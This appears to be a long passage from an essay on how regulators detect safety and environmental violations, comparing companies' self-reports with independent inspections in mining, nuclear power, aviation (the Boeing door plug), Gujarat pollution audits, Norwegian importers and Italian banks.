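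Still, the second book suggests a way to catch this kind of concealment. Managers need fairly accurate information to run a mine, so a company that deceives its regulator will often keep that information in separate records. An inspector who can read those records can compare them with the official ones.

Mines have ten working days to report each injury that meets the federal definition, and MSHA audits these reports by comparing them with other records, such as medical and personnel files. An audit after the explosion at Upper Big Branch found that the mine had had about twice as many accidents in 2009 as it had reported. The case shows how inaccurate an official injury count can be, but Upper Big Branch had a habit of concealment, so its figures cannot be used to estimate how much other mines leave out.

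In late 2010 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) asked 39 coal mines for employees' medical and personnel files. Two operators refused, partly for privacy reasons, and a federal appeals court ruled for MSHA in 2013. Without such files, the auditors would mostly have been comparing the company's reports with other papers the company had prepared for MSHA.

Indirect evidence also suggests that underreporting goes beyond a few bad mines. In a 2013 study of American underground coal mines, Alison Morantz, a law professor, found that unionized mines had fewer deaths and serious injuries than non-union ones but reported more injuries in total. Minor injuries, such as a strained back, are much easier to hide than deaths. The most likely explanation is that union backing makes miners more willing to report minor injuries, though the two kinds of mine may differ in other ways.

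### Whether disclosure is a sign of good policing

A regulator that receives a voluntary disclosure could take it as a sign of a careful company or of a company with more to hide. EPA staff whom Toffel and Short interviewed disagreed. One inspector said a disclosure would make her less suspicious, and another said a facility that makes mistakes in one area is probably making them in others.

The violations that companies disclose are mostly minor. According to the National Law Review, more than 10,000 entities have disclosed violations under the EPA's Audit Policy since 1995, at nearly 28,000 facilities. About 55 percent of the violations fall under a law that mainly requires companies to report the chemicals they hold and release, and 17 percent fall under the Clean Air Act. Pfaff and Sanchirico compared early disclosures with violations that regulators had detected themselves, and found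 that over 90 percent of the disclosed ones concerned reporting and record-keeping. Some of the difference between the two groups comes from the policy's rules, which exclude repeated violations and those that cause serious harm. But the result also fits the model, since filing a missing form costs a company much less than installing a missing pollution filter.

A minor disclosure could still be informative if the company making it has started to police itself seriously. Toffel and Short (2011), in *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, found that facilities that disclosed violations and committed to self-policing went on to improve their compliance and environmental performance. Regulators also shifted enforcement away from these facilities, and Toffel and Short judged that the improvement justified this shift.

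In an earlier version, Toffel and Short (2008) matched 688 facilities that had disclosed violations with facilities that had not, for a sample of 19,986. The matched facilities were in the same industry and had the same numbers of inspections and violations, and the same enforcement record, in each of the two preceding years. Toffel and Short then tracked accidental releases of toxic chemicals, such as those from ruptured tanks, for up to five years.

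After disclosing, facilities had about 20 percent fewer releases and 17 percent fewer inspections than the comparison group. Among facilities with no recent violations, both releases and inspections fell by 23 percent. Among those with recent violations, releases fell by 7 percent, which could easily have been chance, and there was no sign that inspections fell. The difference in releases between the two groups was only borderline statistically significant.

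These results are encouraging, but the facilities chose to disclose, so a new manager who cared about safety might have caused both the disclosure and the improvement. The data on releases also come from the facilities' own reports to the EPA, so a facility could appear to improve because it became less candid, or appear to get worse because it looked harder for releases.

A company's disclosure seems to be a fair reason for a regulator to visit it less often only if the company has a clean record.

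### Whether punishment dries up reporting

Many people who run reporting systems believe that punitive inspection leads companies to hide failures. They argue that if every report leads to a fine, staff will stop writing reports and the regulator will lose information it cannot get any other way. The FAA accepted this argument when it handed its reports to NASA. A 2026 change in how the NRC treats problems that nuclear plants identify themselves raises the same issue.

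In theory, lower penalties can make companies more willing to report their own violations. Livernois and McKenna (1996), in *Truth or Consequences*, added a duty to self-report to a standard model of pollution enforcement and gave the regulator the power to enforce compliance. They found that, under plausible conditions, lower fines for breaking the standard led to more compliance, because a company that expects a small fine is more willing to admit a violation, and the regulator can then make it comply. Some evidence from practice also supports this. Boston College's *Allowing companies limited privilege for self-reporting emissions reduces pollution* (2013) summarizes a study of manufacturers in which reduced penalties for companies that audited and reported themselves were associated with less pollution and fewer inspections.

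But the objection is mainly to punishing the people who report, which is not a reason for regulators to stop inspecting. Without inspections, a company can expect no penalty for staying silent, so even full immunity gives it no reason to report. In an early draft of their study, Toffel and Short (2007) reviewed research that found companies report violations when they fear getting caught, though not every study of the EPA's policy finds that link. Companies also leave things out when nobody is checking. In a Norwegian experiment, companies that audited themselves reported fewer violations than inspectors found on site.

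The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by Short on hundreds of facilities covered by the Clean Air Act, all of which had promised to police themselves. They were more likely to keep that promise if regulators watched them closely, and this surveillance was more effective than threats.

A regulator can reconcile the two positions by setting a low penalty for failures that a company reports and fixes, setting a high one for failures it conceals, and inspecting often enough to make concealment risky. The FAA's written rules come close to this, but the agency gave Southwest leniency without checking that the airline had fixed the problem. At the Upper Big Branch mine, advance warnings that inspectors were coming undermined the inspections.

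Some researchers would pay companies to report their own violations. ESMT Berlin's *How to make firms disclose environmental violations* (2018) describes a proposal by Peng Sun, a professor at Duke University, for a reward that shrinks between one inspection and the next, so that companies lose money by waiting. This could bring in reports even where inspections are infrequent. It would also give companies a reason to exaggerate small problems, so the regulator would need inspectors to check for that.

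## How inspectors find failures and what they overlook

A company's reason to report a failure depends partly on the chance that inspectors would find it anyway. That chance is often lower than the number of visits suggests. An inspector has to look at the right equipment at the right time, recognize the fault, record it in a way that others can use, and check that someone fixes it.

### The steps of an inspection

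Officials start by choosing which sites to visit and what to look at there. At American nuclear plants, inspectors make part of this choice themselves. *Nuclear Power* (2013), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, describes how they pick items using allegations, conversations with staff and the plant's own list of known problems. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission also tells inspectors in its guidance to draw on past experience, but several said they asked colleagues informally because the agency's search tools were hard to rely on.

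An inspector needs access to the equipment while the fault is visible. Insulation may cover the fault, or radiation may keep people away until the plant shuts down. This is partly why acid could eat a deep hole in the lid of the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio while resident inspectors worked on site.

When an NRC inspector sees a problem, the inspector and regional staff decide whether the company fell short of a standard it should have met and whether the problem is more than minor. If they think it is minor, they record no finding and do not pursue it under the agency's main oversight program. Similar problems can warrant different ratings. NRC officials told GAO about two plants where faulty parts had disabled backup pumps that supply cooling water. The agency rated one finding as more serious because the fault affected safety more at that plant.

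Inspectors must also be willing to report the problems they find. Auditors in Gujarat, India, were often unwilling to do so when the company they inspected was paying them. Finally, someone has to check the repair, and the FAA supervisor at Southwest Airlines did not.

### How much a visit can find

Suppose each visit covers a tenth of a plant's equipment, and an inspector who looks at a faulty item recognizes the fault 60 percent of the time. One visit then has a 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 chance of finding a given fault. The chance that twelve visits all miss it is 0.94^12, or about 48 percent, so a year of monthly inspections has about a 52 percent chance of finding it.

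This calculation assumes that the fault lasts all year and that nobody repairs or hides it. It also assumes that each visit covers a fresh random tenth of the equipment, and that an inspector has the same 60 percent chance of recognizing the fault however many colleagues have already overlooked it. The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Chance of finding the fault in twelve visits |
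|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| Inspectors work through the plant in order, a new tenth each time | 65% |
| Inspectors always check the same tenth | 10% |
| All inspectors can recognize the same 60% of faults and none can recognize the rest | 43% |
| The fault lasts for only three of the visits | 17% |
| Inspectors recognize 90% of the faults they look at | 68% |
| Each visit covers a fifth of the equipment | 78% |
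| Good targeting makes the faulty item three times as likely to be in the sample | 91% |

Many inspectors probably miss the same faults, because they often have similar training and use the same checklists. More visits then help only up to a point. If all inspectors are unable to recognize the same 40 percent of faults, even a thousand visits will find at most the other 60 percent.

Targeting improves detection more than any other change in the table, but it depends on inspectors having a good idea of where the faults are. If they are wrong, they will keep inspecting the same tenth of the plant and missing faults elsewhere.

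Inspection is also much better at finding a common problem than a single fault. If ten items have the same defect, one visit has about a 46 percent chance of catching at least one of them, and twelve visits are almost certain to. An agency that inspects only a sample of items can therefore expect to notice bad maintenance across a plant, but it should not expect to find one loose bolt.

### Estimating what inspectors miss

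The 60 percent in the example is invented. A regulator would have trouble measuring the real figure because a missed fault leaves no record, but it can estimate the figure by sending two inspectors separately to the same equipment. Suppose one finds 30 faults, the other finds 20, and 12 are on both lists. The second inspector found 12 of the first one's 30, or 40 percent. If that inspector was equally good at finding all the other faults, 20 is 40 percent of the total, so there are about 50 faults. The two inspectors found 38 of them between them and missed about 12. The estimated total will be too low if some faults are hard for everyone to see, since both inspectors will find the same easy ones.

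Feinstein (1989), in *The Safety Regulation of U.S. Nuclear Power Plants*, instead used the ordinary records of more than a thousand NRC inspections. The approach models separately how often violations occur at a plant and how likely an inspector is to detect them. As with precursor counts, the number of recorded violations depends on both, and a single inspection cannot show how much each contributes.

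Having several inspectors visit the same plants makes it possible to separate differences in violations from differences in detection. Suppose inspector A records an average of six violations at one plant and three at another, while inspector B records four and two. Both record twice as many at the first plant, which suggests that it has more violations. A records 50% more than B at both plants, which suggests that A detects more.

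These figures give only the ratios between inspectors and between plants. If A catches every violation, the plants have six and three, and B catches two-thirds of them. If A catches half, the plants have twelve and six, and B catches a third. To choose between these possibilities, a researcher needs an extra assumption, such as a particular mathematical form for the detection rate, and the estimated number of missed violations can depend heavily on that assumption.

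Feinstein's models also account for violations that last from one inspection to the next. If B overlooks a violation and the plant does not fix it, A may find it on the next visit. A should then record more violations when B made the previous visit than when A did, and the size of the difference helps show how many B missed.

The method works badly if inspectors rarely change places. If each plant had one resident inspector and nobody else ever visited, no amount of data would be enough to tell whether a plant with few recorded violations was clean or its inspector was lax. The method also has trouble distinguishing an inspector who misses a violation from one who sees it and lets it go, which matters because better training would help only with the first. Feinstein also used the models to study how much detection rates varied between inspectors, and whether undetected violations were related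 to abnormal occurrences at the plants. The second comparison is a useful check on the estimates because abnormal occurrences depend less than recorded violations on what an inspector notices.

### Two regions with different standards

The NRC's regional offices recorded very different numbers of problems between 2000 and 2012. GAO compared their findings, and the gap was widest between the Southeast and the West:

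| | Southeast | West |
|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 33 | 21 |
| Inspection hours per reactor | 16,100 | 18,900 |
| Lower-risk findings per reactor | 57 | 154 |
| Lower-risk findings per 1,000 inspection hours | 3.5 | 8.1 |
| More serious findings per reactor | 1.9 | 2.2 |

Western inspectors spent about 17 percent more time per reactor, which explains only a small part of the difference in findings. Reactor age does not explain the rest, because NRC officials expected older reactors to have more findings and the western ones were about five years younger on average.

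Some of the regional variation may reflect real differences in plant performance. In the Southeast, 94 percent of reactors belonged to companies with more than one plant, compared with 24 percent in the West. Such companies can share staff and lessons between plants, and NRC officials said their plants typically perform better. The officials also thought maintenance quality might matter, but GAO did not have the data to test this.

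But the similar rates of serious findings suggest that much of the gap came from how inspectors treated small problems. If the western plants had been worse by the same factor on serious problems, their region would have had about 110 serious findings instead of 46. Serious findings did vary by region, with 3.9 per reactor in the Midwest, but much less than minor ones.

Some NRC officials, including resident inspectors in the West, told GAO that the western office pursued minor findings more aggressively. They also said that managers in different regions disagreed about which issues were more than minor. An office could record several related issues as one finding or as several. Local habits affect serious findings less because headquarters officials help review them.

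A ranking of nuclear plants by their number of minor findings would therefore partly reflect which regional office oversees each plant. GAO recommended that the NRC analyze the causes of the differences between regions, and the NRC agreed.

### When companies know that a test is coming

The sampling calculation assumes that a plant is in the same condition whether or not an inspector is there. A published inspection schedule undermines this assumption even more than the last-minute warnings at Upper Big Branch did, because everyone knows the dates well in advance.

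Many American monitors for particle pollution run only one day in six. By the EPA's 1993 figures, running one every day costs about twice as much, $41,000 a year per site compared with $21,000. The EPA publishes each year's monitoring dates in advance. A county whose readings exceed the limit faces stricter controls on its factories and may eventually lose federal highway money.

Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to measure particles in the air around 1,193 of these sites between 2001 and 2013. Pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the usual difference between weekdays and weekends. Very little in the weather or the economy follows a six-day cycle, so the monitoring schedule is the most likely explanation.

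Zou's other comparisons support this. The six-day pattern did not appear at sites that measured pollution every day, or around monitors for pollutants that had no legal limit. When the EPA's partners retired a one-day-in-six monitor, the gap at that site closed because pollution rose on the formerly monitored days and barely changed on the others. People therefore seem to have been cutting pollution on monitored days without making up for it later. This made the air a little cleaner one day in six, but anyone who relied on the readings would have underestimated pollution on the other five days.

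The gap was larger than average when the stakes were high. It was over 7 percent when the county's readings in the previous month had been above the annual limit, and close to zero when its air had recently been clean.

Local governments may have been partly responsible for the gap in pollution between monitored and unmonitored days. Factories do not usually see last month's readings, but the local agencies that run the monitors do. On monitored days, cities were also about 10 percent more likely to issue a public warning asking people to drive less and save energy. Zou estimates that this affected only about 100 of 6,232 warnings, so warnings alone probably do not explain the gap.

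The EPA Office of Inspector General's *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* (2025) later found a similar problem, but at sites on a different monitoring schedule. It used pollution estimates for 2014 to 2020 that combine satellite and other data. At sites that monitor one day in three, where Zou had found no clear gap, pollution was about 9 percent higher on unmonitored days. The result was inconclusive for sites that monitor one day in six, where Zou had found a gap. The two studies used different data and periods, so they are decent evidence that gaps exist but poor evidence about which schedule is safest.

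The inspector general's office also found a gap of about 4 percent at daily sites when they were offline. Daily monitors are scheduled to run every day, so the published schedule cannot explain this gap. Monitors may break down more often in bad air, or someone may be switching them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou looked for deliberate shutdowns by checking whether monitors took fewer samples on days when the local government had issued a pollution alert. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, took 33 percent fewer samples on those days, and 14 metropolitan areas had clusters of monitors with a similar pattern.

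The inspector general's office recommended giving the monitoring schedule only to the agencies and laboratories that need it, and the EPA agreed. This should make it harder for factories to plan around the dates, but the local agencies will still know them. The office also recommended regularly checking the monitors against other measurements, which seems more promising because it could catch manipulation by factories or local agencies.

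A manufacturer can go further and design its product to perform differently during a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect a laboratory emissions test from signals such as the position of the steering wheel. The software ran the pollution controls fully during the test and cut them back on the road, where some cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The EPA publicly accused the company in September 2015, after outside researchers had measured the exhaust of cars on the road. The laboratory readings were accurate, so repeating the test would not have exposed the software.

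How much advance notice of an inspection matters depends on the fault. A factory can slow production for a day, but it cannot replace an undersized pipe overnight. In Zou's data, one of the best predictors of a large pollution gap was a concentration of wood-product manufacturers, which pollute heavily and often have spare capacity. Announced visits may even work better for faults that a company cannot hide, because the right staff and documents will be ready.

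### The missing bolts at Boeing

Inspectors can also overlook a problem that the company has already told them about. On January 5, 2024, a door plug blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737-9 at about 14,800 feet, soon after the plane left Portland, Oregon. A door plug is a panel that fills an opening in the fuselage where some airlines have an emergency exit. Seven passengers and a flight attendant had minor injuries.

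The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American air accidents, traced the cause to Boeing's factory in Renton, Washington. Its *In-Flight Separation of Left Mid Exit Door Plug, Alaska Airlines Flight 1282* (2025) recounts that Boeing staff opened the plug on September 18, 2023, so that a contractor could replace damaged rivets. The next evening, someone whom investigators never identified closed it without the four bolts needed to hold it in place.

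Boeing's rules required a removal record whenever workers disturbed a part that had already passed inspection. A record for the door plug would have led to a new inspection after workers closed it, but nobody created one, so nobody inspected the plug. On September 20 a Boeing quality inspector approved the rivet work after checking that other people had signed for each step, without looking at the plane. The evening before, Boeing staff had exchanged a photograph that showed three of the four places where bolts were missing, but they were discussing how to put the interior back.

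FAA inspectors had almost no chance of noticing that these bolts were missing. The empty holes were visible for about a day at most before wall panels covered them, and the FAA audited individual products at Renton only about once a week. Workers also rarely opened a plug. Between the start of 2022 and September 2023, Boeing recorded openings on only six planes, in a factory building about 30 or more a month. When the FAA ordered checks of the same model after the accident, airlines found the bolts in place on all the other planes they inspected.

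Missing or faulty removal records were a much more common problem, and a sampling program should be able to find them. The instruction on when to create a removal record was more than 50 pages long and contained more exceptions than guidance on when it applied. Boeing substantially revised it 11 times between 2013 and 2023. From 2018 to 2023, the instruction came up in 16 compliance cases. Boeing disclosed nine of them itself, and the FAA raised the other seven.

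The FAA therefore knew about the problem from both self-reporting and its own work. But in the year to September 2023, its inspectors carried out 76 audits at Renton and recorded 68 alleged violations, none of which referred to the removal instruction. The inspectors said they typically found misplaced tools and debris, routine departures from work instructions, and gaps in training.

An inspector can check every removal record and still miss a removal that nobody recorded. To find it, the inspector has to start from the plane or some other trace of the work. Boeing had such a trace in its log of production problems, where a September 17 entry was about opening the plug and included a note that staff would have to write a removal record first. Comparing that log with the removal records could have revealed that one was missing, much as comparing the two sets of books at Upper Big Branch revealed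 hazards.

The NTSB faulted the FAA's audit-planning and record-keeping systems because they did not help inspectors connect repeated problems with one process. The FAA decided how many audits each factory needed with a scoring tool, which rated Renton as high risk. But Boeing's factories would always get that rating because of their output and their number of models and suppliers, so the score gave inspectors little idea of where in the factory to look. None of the inspectors the NTSB interviewed knew how the tool identified areas to focus on. The FAA also typically destroyed enforcement records five years after closing a case, although the trouble with removals went back at least ten years.

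The FAA's follow-up also failed. The agency accepted each of Boeing's corrective actions, which included revised instructions, workshops and reminders to staff, but workers kept removing parts without recording it. Only five FAA inspectors covered the 737 line. More might have helped, but the shortage does not explain why the agency made so little use of the 16 cases it already had.

The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General had criticized the same weaknesses eight months before the NTSB finished. Its audit report, *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024), concluded that those processes were not effective. According to AIN (2024), the audit found that the FAA did not use data to target its inspections and did not require inspectors to review "first article inspections", in which a manufacturer checks that the first part from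 a new production process matches the design.

*FAA's failing system of monitoring Boeing blasted by federal watchdog* (Anchorage Daily News, 2024) reports that FAA policy required only 18 audits a year for all of Boeing and its suppliers. The inspector general called this inadequate for such a large and complex manufacturer. The FAA exceeded its minimum from 2021 to 2023, so a regulator that judged itself by audits completed would have thought it was doing well. Hopkins saw the same weakness in counting safety tests done on time.

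After the accident, the FAA put more inspectors in the Renton factory and audited the 737 line. The audit found violations in manufacturing process control, parts handling and storage, and product control. Process control had already accounted for 33 of the 68 alleged violations in the routine audits, so at least some of the problems the special audit found were of a familiar kind. It is hard to say how much the routine audits would have caught with the same effort, because after the accident the inspectors had more time and a better idea of where to look.

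The FAA also began hiring more than 15 inspectors for Boeing and its suppliers, and told CBS News that it had "fundamentally changed" its oversight of the company. The NTSB's recommendations are mostly about making better use of what inspectors find. NTSB's *In-flight structural failure, Alaska Airlines flight 1282* recommends that the FAA keep its records for longer than five years, track repeated problems with particular manufacturing processes, and consider whether last year's repairs worked before it plans next year's audits.

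## Experiments comparing self-reports with independent checks

Investigators found the second set of books at Upper Big Branch and the missing removal record at Boeing because they searched thoroughly after accidents. Such cases prove that reporting can fail, but they don't show how much companies leave out in an ordinary year. Measuring that requires checking companies that weren't chosen because they looked suspicious. A few regulators have done this by selecting companies at random or nearly at random.

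### One form, two ways to fill it in

In 2007 Norway's environment agency began enforcing its rules on hazardous substances in imported goods such as toys, electronics and construction products. It had barely enforced them before and knew little about which importers complied, so it drew firms at random from a list of about 2,000 that imported goods from Asia. *Monitoring and enforcement of environmental regulations* (Telle, 2012) reports the results of the first three rounds.

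Firms of similar type and size were randomly assigned to either an on-site audit or a self-audit. The data cover 114 on-site audits and 420 self-audits. Both used the same form, about eight pages long, with questions on the firm's knowledge of the rules, the substances in its products and its handling of hazardous waste. An official filled in the form during an on-site audit, while firms doing a self-audit filled it in themselves and mailed it back. Officials then read every form and recorded whether it showed a violation. The forms looked the same for both kinds of audit, but the agency had only a handful of staff on this work, so an official reading a form might sometimes have recognized the firm from a visit.

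Officials recorded at least one violation in 54 percent of the on-site audits and 30 percent of the self-audits. The two groups of firms differed only by chance, so these rates imply that an on-site audit was 80 percent more likely to find a violation. (Telle writes that self-audits detected violations in "80 percent fewer" firms, but 30 is 44 percent less than 54.) Given the sample sizes, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from 14 to 34 percentage points.

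If the visiting officials caught every violator, self-audits caught about 56 percent of them. The officials probably missed some, so the true rate was probably lower. The figures also count firms rather than violations, so a firm that admitted one late form but left out three banned substances is recorded the same way as a firm that admitted everything. The agency did not record how serious each violation was, so it is unclear whether the self-audits missed mainly trivial or mainly dangerous breaches.

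The experiment also can't separate concealment from ignorance. An importer may leave a banned substance off the form to hide it, or because the importer never asked the factory and doesn't know the toy contains it. Ignorance is plausible here because the agency had hardly enforced the rules before. Telle first called the gap "evasive reporting", but conceded in a footnote that it might reflect ignorance, some of it self-imposed. The published version, Telle (2013), uses the safer term "under-reporting".

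Whether importers are hiding violations or don't know about them matters for policy. A lower penalty for reporting does nothing to importers who don't know what is in their products. They need guidance or a reason to test their products. A researcher could distinguish concealment from ignorance by telling a random half of the firms what their products contained before they filled in the form. If those firms still left violations out, ignorance would not explain the omissions, and the researcher could attribute them to concealment.

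Self-audits may still find more violators than inspections for the same money. If a visit costs the agency five times as much as processing a mailed form, the money for 50 visits would pay for 250 forms. The visits would find about 27 violators, and the forms about 75. But the agency would keep missing firms that can't see their own violations or won't admit them.

### When the company chooses the auditor

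In 1996 the High Court of Gujarat, in India, required plants with a high potential to pollute to hire outside auditors. The auditors visited each plant three times a year, measured its emissions and reported to the state's pollution regulator. Under the rules, an audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row and could lose its certification for inaccurate reports. But each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for a year's audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the area, cost about 40,000.

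Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement on 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat in 2009 and 2010. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. For the rest, the researchers and the regulator made four changes:

- they assigned auditors to plants at random;
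- they paid every auditor from a central fund, at a flat 45,000 rupees per plant in the first year;
- they had engineering colleges repeat a random 20 percent of the readings, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks;
- in the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings had matched the repeats.

Toward the end, the colleges also re-checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not know this might happen. Auditors had reported that 7 percent of those plants were over the legal limit for particles in their chimney smoke, but the colleges found that 59 percent were.

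The old auditors also reported that 73 percent of plants had pollution readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges' re-checks found only 19 percent in that range. The re-checks ruled out the possibility that plants were clustered there because they spent just enough on pollution control to comply. They also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who had measured a very clean plant would have had no reason to report a mediocre reading, so it seems that many auditors never took the readings at all. The low price of an audit also suggests this.

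The table compares what companies or their auditors reported with what the independent check found. The Norway figures are shares of firms with a violation, and the Gujarat figures are shares of readings over the limit.

| Who reported | Reported | Independent check | Reported as a share of found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norwegian importers, about themselves | 30% | 54% | 56% |
| Gujarat auditors paid by the plant, all pollutants | 15.5% | 44.3% | 35% |
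| Gujarat auditors paid by the plant, particles only | 7% | 59% | 12% |
| Gujarat auditors under the new system, all pollutants | 33.1% | 38.5% | 86% |

The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Nine audit firms in the first year and 15 in the second worked under both systems at once, and the same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant when the plant was not paying it, so better auditors do not explain the drop. This goes further than the Norwegian result because an importer may not know what is in a toy, while these auditors had shown that they could measure smoke.

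Temporary cleanups for audits can't explain much of the gap between the auditors' readings and the colleges'. Auditors arranged their visits in advance and the colleges did not, so plants could have run their filters only for the auditors, much as polluters near EPA monitors cleaned up on scheduled days. But auditors under the new system also arranged their visits in advance, and their readings nearly matched the colleges'.

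It is harder to tell which of the four changes produced the results, because Duflo and colleagues introduced them together. Reported pollution jumped under the new system at the start of the second year, when pay began to depend on accuracy, and did not jump elsewhere. This suggests that the bonus had its own effect, but it is not experimental evidence. Duflo and colleagues argue that the changes depend on each other. If plants could still choose their auditors, an auditor would gain from a reputation for leniency even with some re-checks, and a flat fee would do little if a plant could top it up with a bribe. That seems right, and a regulator that copied only the cheapest change should not expect the same result.

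About six months after the last audits, pollution was also lower at plants under the new system, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop was in water pollution, and it came from the dirtiest plants. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This fits the regulator's practice of keeping its harshest penalties, such as cutting off a plant's electricity, for readings far above the limit. A few extremely dirty plants under the old system also account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the most extreme readings, the difference shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

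The study has some weak points. When choosing old-system plants to re-check, the researchers favored those whose auditors also worked under the new system, rather than choosing at random. Also, around three in ten plants filed no audit report in a given year, so honest auditing could not help detect problems at those plants, and the new system did not clearly change that share.

### Bad loans in Italian banks

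Importers and small textile plants are very different from a reactor operator that reports to its regulator constantly, but banks are somewhat closer. Italian banks send information on their balance sheets and lending to the Bank of Italy, the country's central bank, every month. They have a reason to make that information look better than it is. When a bank admits that a borrower can't repay, the loss reduces the capital that regulators require it to hold, so it may prefer to lend the borrower more and report the loan as healthy. A hidden bad loan resembles the dead generator, because the bank runs normally until it needs the money.

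In *The Real Effects of Bank Supervision* (2020), Passalacqua, Angelini and colleagues studied surprise inspections of Italy's mutual banks, which are small local lenders, between 2010 and 2017. Each year the Bank of Italy sets aside the healthier banks, ranks the other 143 or so with a confidential formula, and inspects about 77 of them. The remaining 66 or so are a natural comparison group because they go uninspected in large part because of a shortage of inspectors.

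The selection is not entirely random, because supervisors hand-pick about seven banks a year, some of them after tips from whistleblowers. But before the inspections, the inspected and uninspected banks were similar on most measures except profitability, and their bad loans had been following similar trends. Passalacqua and colleagues also got similar results when they compared only inspected banks, using differences in the month inspectors arrived.

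After an inspection, a bank's stock of bad loans rose by 3 to 4 percent relative to the comparison group, or roughly €1.2 million at an average bank. The increase came within the first quarter, so the inspectors almost certainly caused it. Passalacqua and colleagues also give a figure of 12 percent, but they seem to have added up the same difference over four quarters.

If the inspectors found every hidden bad loan, the banks had been reporting about 97 percent of the total. That is far better than in Norway or Gujarat, perhaps because a banker who expects another inspection has less to gain from hiding a loan. The Bank of Italy inspected 384 of the 438 banks at least once in those eight years. But 97 percent is probably too high, because teams of about five people spent an average of 66 days at each bank and can't have judged every loan correctly. The figure also covers only loans to borrowers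 who are insolvent or nearly so, which are presumably the hardest to disguise.

Whether a loan is bad is also partly a matter of opinion. An inspector who reclassifies a loan may be correcting a lie, or may just be more pessimistic than the bank about the borrower. The borrowers' later performance doesn't show which is true, because inspected banks cut lending to the firms with reclassified loans, and losing credit can itself cause a firm to fail.

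Other regulators may learn more from which records the inspectors read than from the percentage. The inspectors could see loan applications, approval documents and emails between the bank and the borrower, none of which the monthly reports include. The bank had written these records to run its business, much as Massey's managers kept their second book at Upper Big Branch.

### Finding failures and preventing them

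An inspection can do good even if the inspector finds little, because companies may behave better afterwards. A regulator can easily confuse this effect with detection. If violations fall after a round of inspections, the inspections may have prevented some, but the fall does not show what share of the existing violations the inspectors found.

To test prevention, the Norwegian agency sent a random group of importers a letter announcing that it would audit many more firms, and it re-audited a random selection of firms a year after their first audit.

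The letter made no detectable difference. Officials later found violations at 41 percent of the firms that got it and 33 percent of those that didn't, a gap that chance could easily explain and that mostly disappears after adjusting for the type of firm. Telle suspects that the agency's leniency explains this. The agency usually warns violators first and punishes only those who fail to respond. A higher chance of an audit therefore mainly meant a higher chance of a warning, and a firm could safely wait for one before learning the rules. Another possible reason is that some firms didn't read the letter.

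An actual audit had a large effect. Officials found violations at 26 percent of firms audited the year before, compared with 41 percent of other firms. The drop was 28 percentage points after a visit and 12 after a self-audit. Firms seem to have learned something even from filling in a form, but some of what they learned may have been which answers to give, since most of the later audits were also self-audits. Telle found much the same overall drop after adjusting for the type of the later audit, but that does not entirely rule out this explanation.

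The best-known evidence on prevention comes from workplace safety. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 workplaces in dangerous industries that California's safety agency had chosen at random for inspection with 409 similar workplaces that had no inspection. Random selection matters because inspectors often go to a site after an accident or a complaint. Injuries may well fall after an unusually bad year even without an inspection, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the effect of inspections.

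Levine and colleagues found that injuries fell by about 9 percent at the inspected workplaces and the cost of injury claims fell by 26 percent. They took both figures from workers' compensation claims, not from the injury logs that employers keep for the safety agency. They found no sign of lower sales or employment. A US Department of Labor review of the paper rated the evidence as moderate. The safety agency had chosen the inspected workplaces at random, but the researchers did not know which others had been in the draw, so they had to build their own comparison group. Inspectors also had some discretion over which of the selected workplaces they visited.

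*Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023), a later study by the same researchers, uses a cleaner random assignment of inspections. From 1999 to 2014, the federal agency OSHA drew up yearly lists of workplaces that had reported high injury rates. When a local office could not inspect its whole list, software picked the sites at random. The study estimates that each inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, again a reduction of about 9 percent. It also calculates that OSHA could have prevented up to twice as many by inspecting the sites where inspections were likely to prevent the most injuries.

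This time employers supplied the injury figures, so inspections might have changed what they reported. Johnson and colleagues point out that an employer may log more injuries after being fined for poor records, or fewer to avoid another visit. They therefore focused on injuries serious enough to keep someone off work, which are harder to leave out.

OSHA regularly audited a random sample of the employers in this survey, compared their answers with their injury logs, and imposed large fines for inaccurate answers. Unlike the checks in Norway and Gujarat, these audits found little misreporting. They could not catch injuries that were also missing from the logs, though, and other researchers have found that American injury surveys record amputations fairly accurately but often miss slow-developing conditions such as carpal tunnel syndrome.

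The lottery had the same weakness as OSHA's oversight of Texas City, because its lists depended on injury rates. The Center for Progressive Reform's *Updating OSHA Inspection Policies* notes that this kind of targeting also misses firms whose rates are low because they report inaccurately. OSHA added some workplaces with suspiciously low reported rates to its lists to check their data, but Johnson and colleagues removed them from the sample. The 9 percent figure therefore applies to workplaces that reported high injury rates.

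### What carries over to rare accidents

Most of these regulators counted broken rules, and the injury studies counted harm that had already happened. Only the Italian inspectors looked for something like a latent condition, and none of the regulators was looking for precursors of a rare catastrophe.

Independent checks found 80 percent more violators in Norway, about eight times as many plants over the particle limit in Gujarat, and 3 to 4 percent more bad loans in Italy. These gaps vary too much for a nuclear regulator to use any of them to estimate the true number of precursors from the number reported.

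Companies in hazardous industries also have different reasons to look for faults. A reactor accident could ruin the operator, whereas air pollution in Gujarat mostly harms the neighbors. A reactor operator may therefore find a larger share of its own faults than the importers did, but it won't necessarily report a larger share of those it finds.

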